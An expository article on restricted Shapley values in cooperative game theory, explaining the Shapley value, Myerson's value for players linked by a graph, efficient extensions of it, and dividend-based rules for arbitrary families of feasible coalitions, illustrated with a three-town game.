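# Restricted Shapley values: dividing the gains of cooperation when only some coalitions are feasible or observed

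## Coalition games, the Shapley value, and coalitions with no known worth

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together and how they might divide the proceeds. The Shapley value, a central tool of the field, was published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It gives each player a payoff equal to an average of what that player adds to the groups of other players. Economists use it to divide the costs and profits of joint projects, and political scientists use it to measure voting power. Calculating it requires the worth of every possible group, meaning what the group could achieve on its own. Some of these worths are often missing, because a group cannot form or because nobody has found out what it could do. A restricted Shapley value is a rule for dividing the gains in such a case. There are several such rules, and they can divide the same gains differently.

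### The Shapley formula

A coalition game with transferable worth (called a "TU game" in the literature) consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v. A coalition S is any non-empty group of players, and its worth v(S) is the total its members can achieve together. The empty group has worth zero. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes v(S) as what the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. A single number for a group makes sense only if its members measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely to one another, as people can with money.

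Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2015), in *The value in games with restricted cooperation*, give an example with three regions along a river, where region 2 lies between the other two. Each region can build at most one harbour, and regions can save costs by sharing one. A region on its own saves nothing. Regions 1 and 2 together save 2, as do regions 2 and 3, but regions 1 and 3 together save 0. All three together save 7, and the problem is how to split this saving among them.

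The Shapley value starts from marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition C is the change in worth when i joins, v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C). Region 1 adds 0 to the empty group, 2 to region 2, 0 to region 3, and 5 to the other two regions together. The payoff φ(i) of player i is a weighted sum of such numbers over every group C that leaves out i, the empty one included:

φ(i) = Σ c!(n − c − 1)!/n! × (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

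Here c is the number of players in C, and c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c (with 0! = 1).

If the players arrive one at a time, in an order drawn uniformly at random from the n! possible orders, the weight is the probability that the players of C, and nobody else, arrive before i. This happens exactly when the players of C come first, in any order, followed by i and then everyone else, in any order. There are c! ways to arrange C and (n − c − 1)! ways to arrange the rest, so the probability is c!(n − c − 1)!/n!. The Shapley value of a player is therefore the player's expected marginal contribution on arrival.

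With three players, a player's contribution has weight 1/3 when it joins the empty group, 1/6 when it joins one other player and 1/3 when it joins the other two. Region 1 gets 0/3 + 2/6 + 0/6 + 5/3 = 2, and region 3 also gets 2 because its position mirrors region 1's. Region 2 adds 0 to the empty group, 2 to either neighbour alone and 7 to both together, so it gets 0/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 7/3 = 3.

The weights for coalitions of any given size add up to 1/n, because a player is equally likely to arrive in any position. Shapley uses this fact in a model of a landlord and n − 1 peasants, in which l labourers grow a crop worth f(l) on the landlord's field and nobody can grow anything without the field. If the landlord arrives in position k, k − 1 peasants are already there, so the landlord contributes f(k − 1). The landlord's payoff is therefore the average of f(0), f(1), ..., f(n − 1). If every peasant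 adds the same amount to the crop, this average is half of the harvest, and the peasants share the other half.

### The axioms behind it

Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division ought to meet. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, states them as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N), the worth of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same payoff.
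- Additivity: if the worths of two games are added together, coalition by coalition, each player's payoff in the combined game is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four on the class of all such games, and the formula above computes it. Many authors use linearity in place of additivity, which adds the requirement that multiplying every worth by the same number multiplies every payoff by that number.

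Serrano gives examples of 100-seat parliaments in which 51 votes pass a bill. In one of them, two parties hold 46 seats each, a third holds 5, and three more hold one seat each. A coalition has worth 1 if it commands a majority and 0 otherwise. The one-seat parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so they are null players and get 0. Any two of the other three parties have a majority, so those three are symmetric, and efficiency then gives each of them 1/3. The party with 5 seats therefore has as much power as each party with 46. The null player, symmetry and efficiency axioms are enough to determine these values without the Shapley formula.

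*Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives Shapley's original, shorter list of three axioms, the first of which is a stronger form of efficiency. Suppose players outside a coalition T add nothing, so that the worth of any coalition S equals the worth of the part of S inside T. Then the members of T must share exactly v(T). Taking T to be all the players gives ordinary efficiency. Taking T to be everyone except one null player gives the null player axiom, because v(T) then equals v(N) and nothing remains for the player left out.

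The efficiency axiom requires the players to divide all of v(N), but it does not ensure that forming the coalition of all players is the best plan. Serrano notes that this is certain only in a superadditive game, where two coalitions with no member in common can always achieve at least as much together as they can separately. He also considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be singled out without additivity, using only efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality requires that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same payoff in both.

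### Unanimity games and dividends

The proof of Shapley's theorem uses unanimity games, which also provide a second way to compute the value. In the unanimity game of a coalition T, every coalition that contains all of T has worth 1, and every other coalition has worth 0. Players outside T are null and players inside T are symmetric, so the axioms require that each member of T get 1/t, where t is the size of T, and that everyone else get 0. If the game is multiplied by a number d, positive or negative, the same argument gives each member of T d/t.

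Every coalition game is a sum of such multiples, in exactly one way. The multiplier d(T) is the dividend of T, the part of its worth not already accounted for by its smaller coalitions. One computes dividends from the bottom up:

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over all smaller coalitions T inside S

A single player's dividend is that player's own worth, a pair's dividend is what the pair achieves beyond its two members' separate worths, and so on. By additivity, the payoff of player i is the sum of d(T)/t over all coalitions T that contain i, so each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members. Since the axioms fix the payoffs in every multiple of a unanimity game, they fix them in every game, and no other rule can satisfy them.

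Random orders give the same result. In the unanimity game of T, the worth jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of T arrives. Each of the t members is equally likely to be last, so each member's expected contribution is again 1/t. The two methods agree on the unanimity games and both are linear, so they agree on every game.

In the harbour example, the single regions and the pair {1,3} have dividend 0, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} each have dividend 2, and the three regions together have dividend 7 − 2 − 2 = 3. Region 1 gets half of 2 and a third of 3, which is 2 in total. Region 2 gets half of each pair's 2 and a third of 3, which is 3 in total, as before. A dividend can be negative, even in a superadditive game, when a large coalition is worth less than the sum of the dividends of the smaller coalitions within it.

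### Two reasons for a missing worth

All of this assumes that the worth v is known for every coalition. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions: 7 for three players, 1,023 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Willson (1993), in *A value for partially defined cooperative games*, looked for a modified value because of this growth, and Černý and Grabisch (2023), in *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, note that complete knowledge of v becomes less likely as n rises. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, had in mind the sharing of project costs, where finding each coalition's worth may require a separate engineering or accounting study.

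Other coalitions lack a worth because they cannot form. In *Characterization of a value for games under restricted cooperation*, Albizuri, Masuya and Zarzuelo (2022) mention players who cannot communicate and players who are incompatible, such as certain political parties. They also mention cases of poor information, such as water projects whose costs and benefits nobody can estimate reliably.

A coalition is feasible if the rules allow it to form, and observed if its worth is available from data, whether or not other coalitions could also form. A missing coalition has no given worth, either because it is infeasible or because it is unobserved. The support of a game is the family of coalitions that do have a given worth. A missing coalition differs from a coalition of worth zero, because zero is a fact about what the members can achieve.

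Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, observes that games with infeasible coalitions and games with unobserved ones have the same formal definition, a set of players with a function on some of its coalitions, and that the difference lies in how one interprets the support. If a coalition is missing because nobody observed it, a complete game exists and the missing worth is a definite number, so any substitute is an estimate and may be wrong. Černý criticises models that ignore unknown worths or replace them with zero because nothing guarantees any relation between the substitute and the real number.

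Replacing unknown worths with zero can cause a large error. Housman constructs a six-player game in which the worths of all coalitions of three and four players are unknown. If the game is known to be superadditive, the coalition {1,2,3,6} must be worth at least 90, because {1,2} is worth 90 and {3,6} is worth 0. It can be worth at most 90, because all six players together are worth 120 and the remaining pair, {4,5}, is worth 30. The same kind of reasoning determines every other unknown worth in the example. In the completed game, the Shapley value gives player 1 a payoff of 62. Willson's modified value, which matches the ordinary formula with zero in place of each unknown worth, gives player 1 only 41.

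Players can also pay to learn unobserved worths. In Masuya's (2024) *A Partially Defined Game with Payments*, players at first know only what each can do alone and what all can do together. They can pay to learn the worths of all pairs, then of all triples, and each payment comes out of the total they have to share. In his example, four players have 25 to divide. Player 4 is worth nothing alone and adds nothing to any single player or pair, but adds 5 to the other three together. Before any examination, player 4 receives 2.75 under a rule that counts the dividend of an unexamined coalition as zero. Learning the worths of the pairs costs 1, and player 4's payoff drops to 0.25. Learning those of the triples costs another 4, after which player 4 receives nothing and the group has 20 left to share. The players therefore have to decide when to stop paying for information, a decision they would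 not face if the pairs and triples could not form.

The worth of an infeasible coalition is undefined, so superadditivity cannot narrow it down and no study could measure it. One may still assign the coalition a number, but that number is a convention and can be judged only by the payoffs it leads to and the axioms those payoffs satisfy. Records alone may not show whether a coalition is infeasible or only unobserved, since two people who never worked together may have been unable to, or may not have done so yet.

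### The three-town game

A small change to the harbour example gives a game for comparing the different rules. Three towns, 1, 2 and 3, lie on a line. Each town alone is worth 1, the neighbouring pairs {1,2} and {2,3} are each worth 4, and all three towns together are worth 10. The coalition {1,3} is missing.

These are the numbers of Calvo and Gutiérrez-López with 1 added for each region in a coalition. They first record a worth of 0 for {1,3} and then forbid that coalition. In their version a single region also has worth 0, so filling the gap with zero gives the same value as filling it with the sum of what regions 1 and 3 earn separately. Adding 1 per region raises that sum to 2, so the two methods give different values.

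Write x for the missing worth v({1,3}). The marginal contributions in the six possible orders of arrival are as follows.

| Order of arrival | Town 1 adds | Town 2 adds | Town 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 10 − x | x − 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | x − 1 | 10 − x | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The Shapley formula cannot be evaluated because the four entries that contain x are undefined. Town 1 has no defined contribution to town 3, nor town 3 to town 1, and each of these contributions has a weight of 1/6. Town 2 is affected more, although it does not belong to the missing coalition, because its undefined contribution to {1,3} has a weight of 1/3.

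Averaging the columns gives (16 + x)/6 to each outer town and (14 − x)/3 to town 2. Each extra unit of x takes 1/3 from town 2 and splits it equally between the other two. When x = 2, towns 1, 2 and 3 get 3, 4 and 3. When x = 4, all three get 10/3, and for larger x town 2 gets the least. If {1,3} can form and the game is superadditive, x lies between 2 and 9, the upper limit being 10 minus the 1 that town 2 can earn alone. Town 2's payoff then lies between 5/3 and 4, which does not settle which town should get the most. If {1,3} cannot form, these bounds on x do not apply.

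Some dividends also can't be determined without x. Each single town has dividend 1 and each neighbouring pair has dividend 2, which accounts for 7 of the 10. The remaining 3 is the sum of the dividends of {1,3} and {1,2,3}, and we need x to split it between them. The axioms also become harder to apply. Towns 1 and 3 make the same contributions wherever we can compare them, but towns 1 and 2 are symmetric only if x equals v({2,3}), which is 4. Symmetry is commonly stated as a requirement that payoffs follow the players when they are relabelled. Albizuri and colleagues find this of little use here, because relabelling can change the support. For example, swapping the names of towns 1 and 2 makes {2,3} the missing coalition.

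There are four main ways to proceed. The first is to supply a worth for {1,3} and apply the ordinary formula. That worth can be set to zero or, as in Myerson's value for players linked by a graph, to the sum of what the two towns earn separately. Derks and Peters (1993), in *A Shapley Value for Games with Restricted Coalitions*, instead replace each coalition in the formula with a subcoalition assigned to it. Their assignment must be monotonic, meaning that if one coalition contains another, its substitute contains the other's substitute. Since towns 1 and 3 can each stand for themselves, the substitute for {1,3} would have to contain both, so it would be {1,3} itself, whose worth is missing.

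Another option is to share only the dividends that the support determines. The coalition {1,3} then has no dividend, and the dividend of all three towns together is whatever remains after subtracting the dividends of the smaller coalitions with a known worth. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López take this approach for any family of feasible coalitions.

One can also leave the missing worth undefined and drop the terms that use it from the formula. The remaining weights add up to 5/6 for each outer town and 2/3 for town 2, so the formula no longer gives an average unless one rescales the weights.

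The last option is to restrict the orders, averaging only over arrivals that never pass through {1,3}. This removes two of the six rows in the table, including some well-defined entries. For example, in the order 1, 3, 2, town 1 arrives first and adds 1. Deleting the whole order discards that entry, which would remain if we deleted only the undefined terms.

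## Myerson's value for players linked by a graph

In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson proposed a way to divide gains among players who can cooperate only through a network of links. His method assigns a worth to each coalition that the network splits into separate pieces, then applies the ordinary Shapley formula. The result, now called the Myerson value, is the best-known rule for such games.

### From links to a new game

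The model adds a graph to a coalition game v. The players are the points of the graph, and a link between two players means that they can deal with each other directly. A coalition is connected if each pair of its members is joined by a chain of links that passes only through members. In the three-town game the links are 1–2 and 2–3. Towns 1 and 3 can deal with each other through town 2 when it is present, but the coalition {1,3} is not connected because town 2 is not in it.

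A disconnected coalition splits into components, which are its largest connected groups. Myerson assumes that the members of a component cooperate with one another and that separate components do not cooperate. A coalition S therefore achieves the sum of what its components achieve. If L is the set of links, the new game is

v^L(S) = the sum of v(C) over all components C of S

A connected coalition has only one component, itself, so it keeps its original worth. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of v^L and requires only the worths of the connected coalitions.

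In the three-town game, only {1,3} is disconnected. Its components are the single towns, so its new worth is 1 + 1 = 2. Setting x = 2 in the table of arrival orders gives payoffs of 3, 4 and 3. Town 2 gets the most because it adds 8 when it arrives last, turning two separate towns worth 2 together into a connected group worth 10.

A central position can bring a much larger advantage. Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, consider a star in which one player is linked to four others, and a game in which a coalition of k players is worth k². Without the centre, the four outer players are disconnected and worth only 4 in total, so a centre that arrives last adds 21, compared with 25 − 16 = 9 if there were no graph. With 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 outer players already present, the centre adds 1, 3, 7, 13 or 21. Its Myerson value is the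 average of these, 9, and each outer player gets 4, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would give each of the five players 5.

Myerson's value can give a share to a player who produces nothing but connects others. Suppose players 1 and 3 produce 6 when they work together, and player 2 produces nothing but is the only link between them. Player 2's marginal contribution to {1,3} is undefined because that coalition cannot form, and all of player 2's other marginal contributions are zero. But in Myerson's game {1,3} has worth 0 and all three players together have worth 6, so each player gets 2.

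### Disconnected coalitions keep a worth

Applied work sometimes describes the Myerson value loosely. In *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis*, Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu (2025) write that it "limits feasible coalitions to connected components", which suggests that the calculation ignores all other coalitions. Their formula, however, correctly gives a disconnected coalition the sum of its components' worths. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that setting this worth to zero is a different method. In the three-town game, it would give town 2 a payoff of more than 4.

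The dividend of a disconnected coalition is zero. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) credits this result to Guillermo Owen, who published it in 1986. Any connected group inside a disconnected coalition lies within one of the coalition's components. The dividends of these groups add up to the worths of the components, so nothing is left for the coalition as a whole. In the three-town game, the dividend of {1,3} is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The undivided 3 is then the dividend of the coalition of all three towns, and each town gets 1 of it. Each town also gets its own 1 and half the dividend of 2 from each linked pair it belongs to, so the totals are again 3, 4 and 3.

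One can also calculate the Myerson value by going through the connected coalitions alone, but the weights are then no longer Shapley's. Take a connected coalition C with c members and b neighbours, meaning outside players with a link to some member. In the formula that Tarkowski and colleagues use, v(C) counts towards the payoff of each member of C with weight

(c − 1)! b!/(c + b)!

and it counts against each neighbour of C with weight

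c!(b − 1)!/(c + b)!

Both numbers are probabilities when players arrive in random order. The first is the probability that a given member completes C before any neighbour arrives, making C a component. The second is the probability that a given neighbour is the first neighbour to arrive and does so after C is complete, making C part of a larger component. Players who are neither members nor neighbours of C make no difference because they cannot affect whether C is a component.

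For town 1, the positive terms are 1/2 × 1 for the town alone, 1/6 × 4 for {1,2} and 1/3 × 10 for all three towns. The negative terms are 1/6 × 1 for town 2 alone and 1/3 × 4 for {2,3}. The total is 3, as before. Town 1's own worth has weight 1/2 here, compared with 1/3 in the ordinary formula, because town 1 also forms a component by itself when town 3 has arrived and town 2 has not. Deleting the disconnected coalitions while keeping Shapley's weights would omit this case.

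The number of connected coalitions can grow exponentially with the number of players, so Tarkowski and colleagues compared three sampling methods for estimating Myerson's value. The best one calculated contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and sampled the rest.

### Component efficiency and fairness

Myerson also justified his value with two axioms. They apply to a rule that assigns payoffs for every possible graph on the same players, with the game v held fixed.

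- Component efficiency: the payoffs within each component of the graph add up to the worth of that component.
- Fairness: adding or removing a link changes the payoffs of its two ends by the same amount.

Fairness requires that two people who begin to cooperate gain equally from it. Myerson's later paper, *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, puts the same condition in terms of threats: a player who refuses to take part cannot hurt a partner more than he hurts himself.

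Exactly one rule satisfies both axioms. The proof of uniqueness is by induction on the number of links. Without links, every player is a component, so component efficiency gives each player the worth he has alone. Now take a graph with some links, and suppose that the axioms determine the payoffs in every graph with fewer links. For any link i–j, fairness requires the difference between the payoffs of i and j to be the same as in the graph without that link, where it is already determined. Adding these differences along a path of links gives the difference between the payoffs of any two players in the same component. Component efficiency gives the component's total payoff, so every payoff is determined.

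Huettner (2026), in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*, explains this by counting equations. Connecting the m players in a component takes only m − 1 links, and each link gives one equation. Component efficiency adds one more, so there are m equations for m unknown payoffs.

For the three towns, the argument gives the payoffs without the Shapley formula. With no links, each town gets 1. With link 1–2 alone, towns 1 and 2 must gain equally and share 4, so they get 2 each and town 3 keeps 1. With link 2–3 alone, towns 2 and 3 get 2 each and town 1 keeps 1. When both links are present, fairness for link 2–3 requires town 2 to get 1 more than town 3, as it does when only link 1–2 is present. Fairness for link 1–2 requires town 2 to get 1 more than town 1, for the same reason. The payoffs add up to 10, so towns 1, 2 and 3 get 3, 4 and 3.

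| Links | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1–2 only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2–3 only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Removing link 2–3 from the full line lowers the payoffs of towns 2 and 3 by 2 each, and fairness requires these two losses to be equal. Town 1, which is not an end of this link, loses 1.

It remains to show that the Myerson value satisfies both axioms, since equations from different links could contradict one another. Fairness follows from comparing the new game with and without the link i–j. A coalition that lacks i or j cannot use the link, so its worth is the same in both versions. The difference between the two games is therefore zero for every such coalition, which makes i and j symmetric in the difference game, and the Shapley value gives them equal payoffs there. By additivity, this payoff is the change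 that the link brings to each of them. For component efficiency, v^L is a sum of separate games, one for each component of the graph. In the game of a component C, everyone outside C is a null player, so the members of C share exactly v(C). They are null players in the games of the other components, so v(C) is also their total payoff.

Myerson's later paper replaces fairness with a condition he calls balanced contributions and arrives at the same rule. The condition requires that player i lose as much when player j gives up all his links as j loses when i gives up all of his. In the three-town game, town 2's payoff falls from 4 to 2 if town 1 withdraws, and town 1's falls from 3 to 1 if town 2 withdraws. The condition also holds for towns 1 and 3, which have no link to each other, since each loses 1 if the other withdraws.

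### When a new link helps

Fairness ensures that two players gain or lose equally from a link between them, so both could lose. Myerson proved that neither loses if the game is superadditive, and he called this property stability.

Suppose i and j form a link, and consider what i adds to any group S on arrival. Before i arrives, S cannot use the link, so its worth is unchanged. After i arrives, the link may join two components that would otherwise be separate, and by superadditivity the joined component is worth at least as much as its two parts. Each of i's contributions is therefore at least as large as without the link, and so is their average. The same reasoning applies to j.

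Superadditivity is necessary for this argument. If two players are worth 1 each alone and only 1 together, a link between them lowers both payoffs from 1 to 1/2. Even in a superadditive game, other players may lose from a new link. Suppose towns 1 and 3 build a direct link and are worth 4 together, like the other pairs. Each town then gets 10/3, so towns 1 and 3 gain 1/3 each and town 2 loses 2/3.

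This effect on others can discourage farsighted players from forming links. Suppose three players are worth 0 alone, 12 in any pair and 15 together. If only players 1 and 2 are linked, the payoffs are 6, 6 and 0. A link between 1 and 3 would change them to 9, 3 and 3, so players 1 and 3 would each gain 3. But players 2 and 3 would then want to link too, which would give everyone 5. Player 1 would end up with less than the original 6, so it does better not to link with player 3.

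Robert Aumann and Myerson studied link formation as a game in 1988. They asked whether players in a voting game could settle on a graph that connects them but lacks some links. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, found a weighted majority game in which this happens. *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* examines players who choose their links independently and receive the Myerson value. The complete graph is stable in many games that are not superadditive, but the players can also end up with a stable graph when another would make some of them better off and none worse off.

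### What happens to efficiency

The Myerson value shares out the sum of the worths of the graph's components, which is v(N) if the graph is connected. With link 2–3 removed, the three towns receive 5 in total, although their worth under v is 10. The Shapley value is still efficient for the new game, because the three towns together are worth only 5 in that game.

The total can therefore depend on the graph. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026) models political parties that are linked if their policies are close enough. A coalition with more than half of the seats forms a government, and one with exactly half does so with probability 1/2. Suppose that four parties with a quarter of the seats each form two separate linked pairs. Each pair is then worth 1/2 and each party gets 1/4, so the payoffs add up to 1. If no two of these parties are linked, every payoff is 0.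 Parties that want to maximise their Myerson value have a reason to stay close to others. With four parties, Kishishita finds that stricter limits on which parties can be linked move their policies towards the centre.

Whether the missing 5 in the three-town game is a defect depends on what a link means. Béal, Casajus and Huettner (2015), in *Efficient extensions of the Myerson value*, distinguish two readings. In Myerson's, unconnected players cannot produce anything together, so a town that has lost its only link cannot help to earn the 10, and there is nothing more to share. In the other, all players can cooperate whatever the graph, and they use their links only to bargain for a better share of the proceeds. The whole of v(N) is then available, and a rule that pays out less leaves part of it unassigned.

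### Sharing the shortfall

Van den Brink, Khmelnitskaya and van der Laan (2011), in *An efficient and fair solution for communication graph games*, give an example of the second reading. A research fund has 12 to distribute among researchers A, B and C. A researcher applying alone cannot secure any particular amount, but joint proposals have priority. A and B could secure 3, A and C 2, and B and C 4. C does not communicate with the others, so the only link is between A and B. The Myerson value gives A and B 3/2 each and C nothing, which leaves 9 in the fund.

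Their solution gives each player the Myerson payoff plus an equal share of the shortfall:

payoff of i = Myerson payoff of i + (v(N) − v^L(N))/n

This is the Shapley value of Myerson's game with the worth of the coalition of all players restored to v(N). Restoring it adds a multiple of the unanimity game of all players, and the Shapley value splits that multiple equally among them. In the example, A and B get 4.5 each and C gets 3.

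The rule still satisfies fairness because everyone receives the same supplement in any given graph, which leaves the difference between two linked players' payoffs unchanged. Van den Brink and colleagues show that their rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, fairness and a condition on how components share the surplus. The last condition requires the amount a component receives beyond its own worth to be the same per member in every component. Together with efficiency, it determines each component's total, and Myerson's argument about chains of links then determines each member's payoff.

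Stability also holds. Suppose that a new link in a superadditive game raises v^L(N) by g. Each of the two players it connects arrives last with probability 1/n and then contributes g more than before. None of the player's other contributions falls, so the player's Myerson payoff rises by at least g/n. This makes up for the g/n that the player loses from the smaller supplement.

Equal sharing violates component efficiency, so a group's payoff is no longer tied to what the group can earn. In the three-town game without link 2–3, each town receives a supplement of 5/3, so the payoffs are 11/3, 11/3 and 8/3, although town 3 can earn only 1 on its own. Losing the link raises town 1's payoff from 3 to 11/3, whereas under the Myerson value it lowers that payoff to 2. An isolated player who adds nothing to any coalition also gets an equal share of the shortfall, while component efficiency would give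 that player nothing.

Béal and colleagues prove that equal sharing is the only repair that is fair and efficient and agrees with Myerson's rule on connected graphs, so any less egalitarian repair must give up one of these properties. When a link is added between two players in different components, fairness keeps the difference between their payoffs the same. Working down from the connected graphs, where the payoffs are Myerson's, gives these differences for every disconnected graph. Two players in the same component can each be compared with a player in another component, which gives the difference between their own payoffs. Efficiency then determines the payoffs themselves. Béal and colleagues also show that equal sharing gives the efficient payoffs closest to Myerson's in Euclidean distance.

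According to *Efficient extensions of communication values*, the average tree solution and the compensation solution, two alternatives to the Myerson value, also have a unique efficient extension of this sort, but the position value, which is based on the contributions of links, has none.

Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, treat the problem more generally. They study efficient extension operators, which are procedures that turn any rule into an efficient one. For games on graphs they impose three conditions:

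- If the original rule is fair in a particular game, the repaired rule is fair in that game as well.
- If two rules always give a player the same payoff, and always pay the same total, the player gets the same after both repairs.
- The repair changes the payoffs by the same average amount in every component.

Equal sharing is the only procedure that satisfies all three conditions. The third condition requires equality between components, so the theorem will not persuade someone who objects to that. The result of Béal and colleagues is a stronger argument for the Myerson value because it does not assume this equality.

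The main alternative is proportional sharing, which multiplies every payoff by the same factor so that the total equals v(N). It preserves the ratios between payoffs but violates fairness. When the three towns lose link 2–3, proportional sharing doubles the Myerson payoffs.

| Rule, with link 1–2 only | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total | Town 2's loss from removing 2–3 | Town 3's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
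| Myerson value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal sharing | 11/3 | 11/3 | 8/3 | 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Proportional sharing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the research fund, proportional sharing would give A and B 6 each and C nothing. It cannot be used when every Myerson payoff is zero, as in Kishishita's parliament without links. André Casajus introduced a different efficient rule in 2007, with a modified version of fairness. It gives A 3.25, B 4.25 and C 4.5. Van den Brink and colleagues object that this rule favours the researcher who works alone.

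All of these repairs take v(N) as the right total. If a game is not superadditive, the "shortfall" can be negative, and sharing it equally then takes money from everyone. Funaki and colleagues note that the target can instead be the highest total that separate coalitions can reach.

### Can separate groups earn their worths side by side?

Adding up the worths of components makes sense only if separate groups can earn these amounts at the same time. Suppose that towns 1 and 3 could each earn 1 alone, but from the same passing ships. If both try, they earn 1 between them, so the worth of {1,3} should be 1 instead of 2. The payoffs would then be 17/6, 13/3 and 17/6, so the component sum gives town 2 a third of a unit too little. The problem is worse with no links at all, because component efficiency then requires a payoff of 1 each for towns 1 and 3, although together they earn only 1.

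Kishishita's parliament avoids this problem because it defines a coalition's worth as its probability of governing. The two pairs of parties cannot both govern, but each pair has a worth of 1/2, so the worths add up to one government. If half of the seats had counted as a certain win, the sum over the components would have been two governments.

The main defence of component sums is that a worth is meant to be a guarantee. Myerson, in his later paper, and Shapley both take v(S) to be what the members of S can secure together without anyone else's cooperation. If two separate groups can each secure 1 whatever the others do, they can both carry out their plans at once and earn at least 2 in total. On this definition, town 1 in the ships example is not worth 1, because town 3 can take some of its trade.

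The defence has a drawback, since a guaranteed amount may be well below what a group would usually earn. It is also hard to apply to recorded worths, because a group earned them while others behaved in a certain way, and those others might behave differently if the graph changed. A further difficulty arises if {1,3} could form but nobody has observed it. In a superadditive game, the component sum is the lowest possible worth of the pair, so using it gives town 2 the highest payoff that the known worths allow.

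Another response is to let the worth of a component depend on the links elsewhere in the graph. Noemí Navarro showed in 2007 that component efficiency and fairness still single out one rule. This approach requires much more information, however, because each component can have a different worth in every graph in which it appears. Fairness and balanced contributions also no longer lead to the same payoffs. In an example of Huettner's, player 3 receives a dollar whenever players 1 and 2 have a link, and nobody earns anything else. If players 1 and 3 are also linked, fairness gives player 3 the whole dollar, because removing their link would not affect it. Balanced contributions gives each player a third, because player 1 could withdraw from all links, including the one with player 2, and player 3 would then lose the dollar.

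## Sharing dividends when any family of coalitions may be feasible

Myerson's method works because a graph splits every coalition into components with no member in common. Other restrictions can leave groups that overlap. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López consider three players, where players 2 and 3 are incompatible and so can't belong to the same coalition. Each player can act alone, and player 1 can work with either of the others. The largest feasible coalitions are then {1,2} and {1,3}, which both contain player 1.

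Adding the worths of {1,2} and {1,3} counts player 1 twice. Suppose each player earns 1 alone and working in pairs brings no benefit, so each pair is worth 2. The sum is 4, although the three players can earn only 3. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López avoid the double counting by adding up dividends instead of worths.

### Where component sums still work

Component worths can still be added without counting any player twice under some restrictions that no graph can describe. For example, some players may talk to each other only when many others are present, as in a committee. Myerson's later paper covers such cases by replacing links with conferences, which are groups of two or more players who might meet to make joint plans. Two players are connected if they attend the same conference, or if a chain of conferences leads from one to the other and each shares a member with the next, who acts as a go-between.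 A component is a connected group that can't be enlarged. Two components never overlap, because a common member would join them into one.

Conferences cannot represent incompatible players. If {1,2} and {1,3} are conferences, player 1 connects players 2 and 3, so all three can coordinate in the model.

*The Myerson Value for Union Stable Systems* (Algaba, Bilbao and colleagues, 1999) identifies exactly which families allow component sums. A family of feasible coalitions is union stable if the union of any two feasible coalitions with a common member is also feasible. In such a family, the largest feasible coalitions inside any group are disjoint, since two that overlapped would have a larger feasible union. Conversely, if two feasible coalitions A and B overlap but their union is not feasible, no feasible coalition inside the union contains both. A and B therefore lie in different largest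 feasible coalitions inside the union, and these overlap.

### Dividends on any family

The dividend method needs no condition on the family. One works upwards from the smallest coalitions, as in an ordinary game, but subtracts only the dividends of feasible ones:

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over all smaller feasible coalitions T inside S, if S is feasible

d(S) = 0, if S is missing

Each feasible coalition divides its dividend equally among its members. A player's payoff is the sum of these shares, or zero if the player belongs to no feasible coalition. Albizuri and colleagues call this rule the R-value. They show that it coincides with the "unanimity solution" in *The Shapley value for arbitrary families of coalitions* (Aguilera, Di Marco and Escalante, 2010). That solution starts from the payoffs in unanimity games and extends them to other games by linearity.

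In the three-town game, the R-value gives the same payoffs as the Myerson value.

| Feasible coalition | Worth | Dividend | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 each | 1 each | 1 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Town 2 belongs to four of these coalitions and gets 4, while each outer town belongs to three and gets 3.

Setting a missing coalition's dividend to zero moves gains to larger coalitions. Suppose towns 1 and 3 could earn 5 together. In the complete game, they would have a dividend of 3, the coalition of all three towns would have a dividend of zero, and the payoffs would be 3.5, 3 and 3.5. If {1,3} is missing, that 3 becomes the dividend of the three-town coalition, and town 2 receives a third of it.

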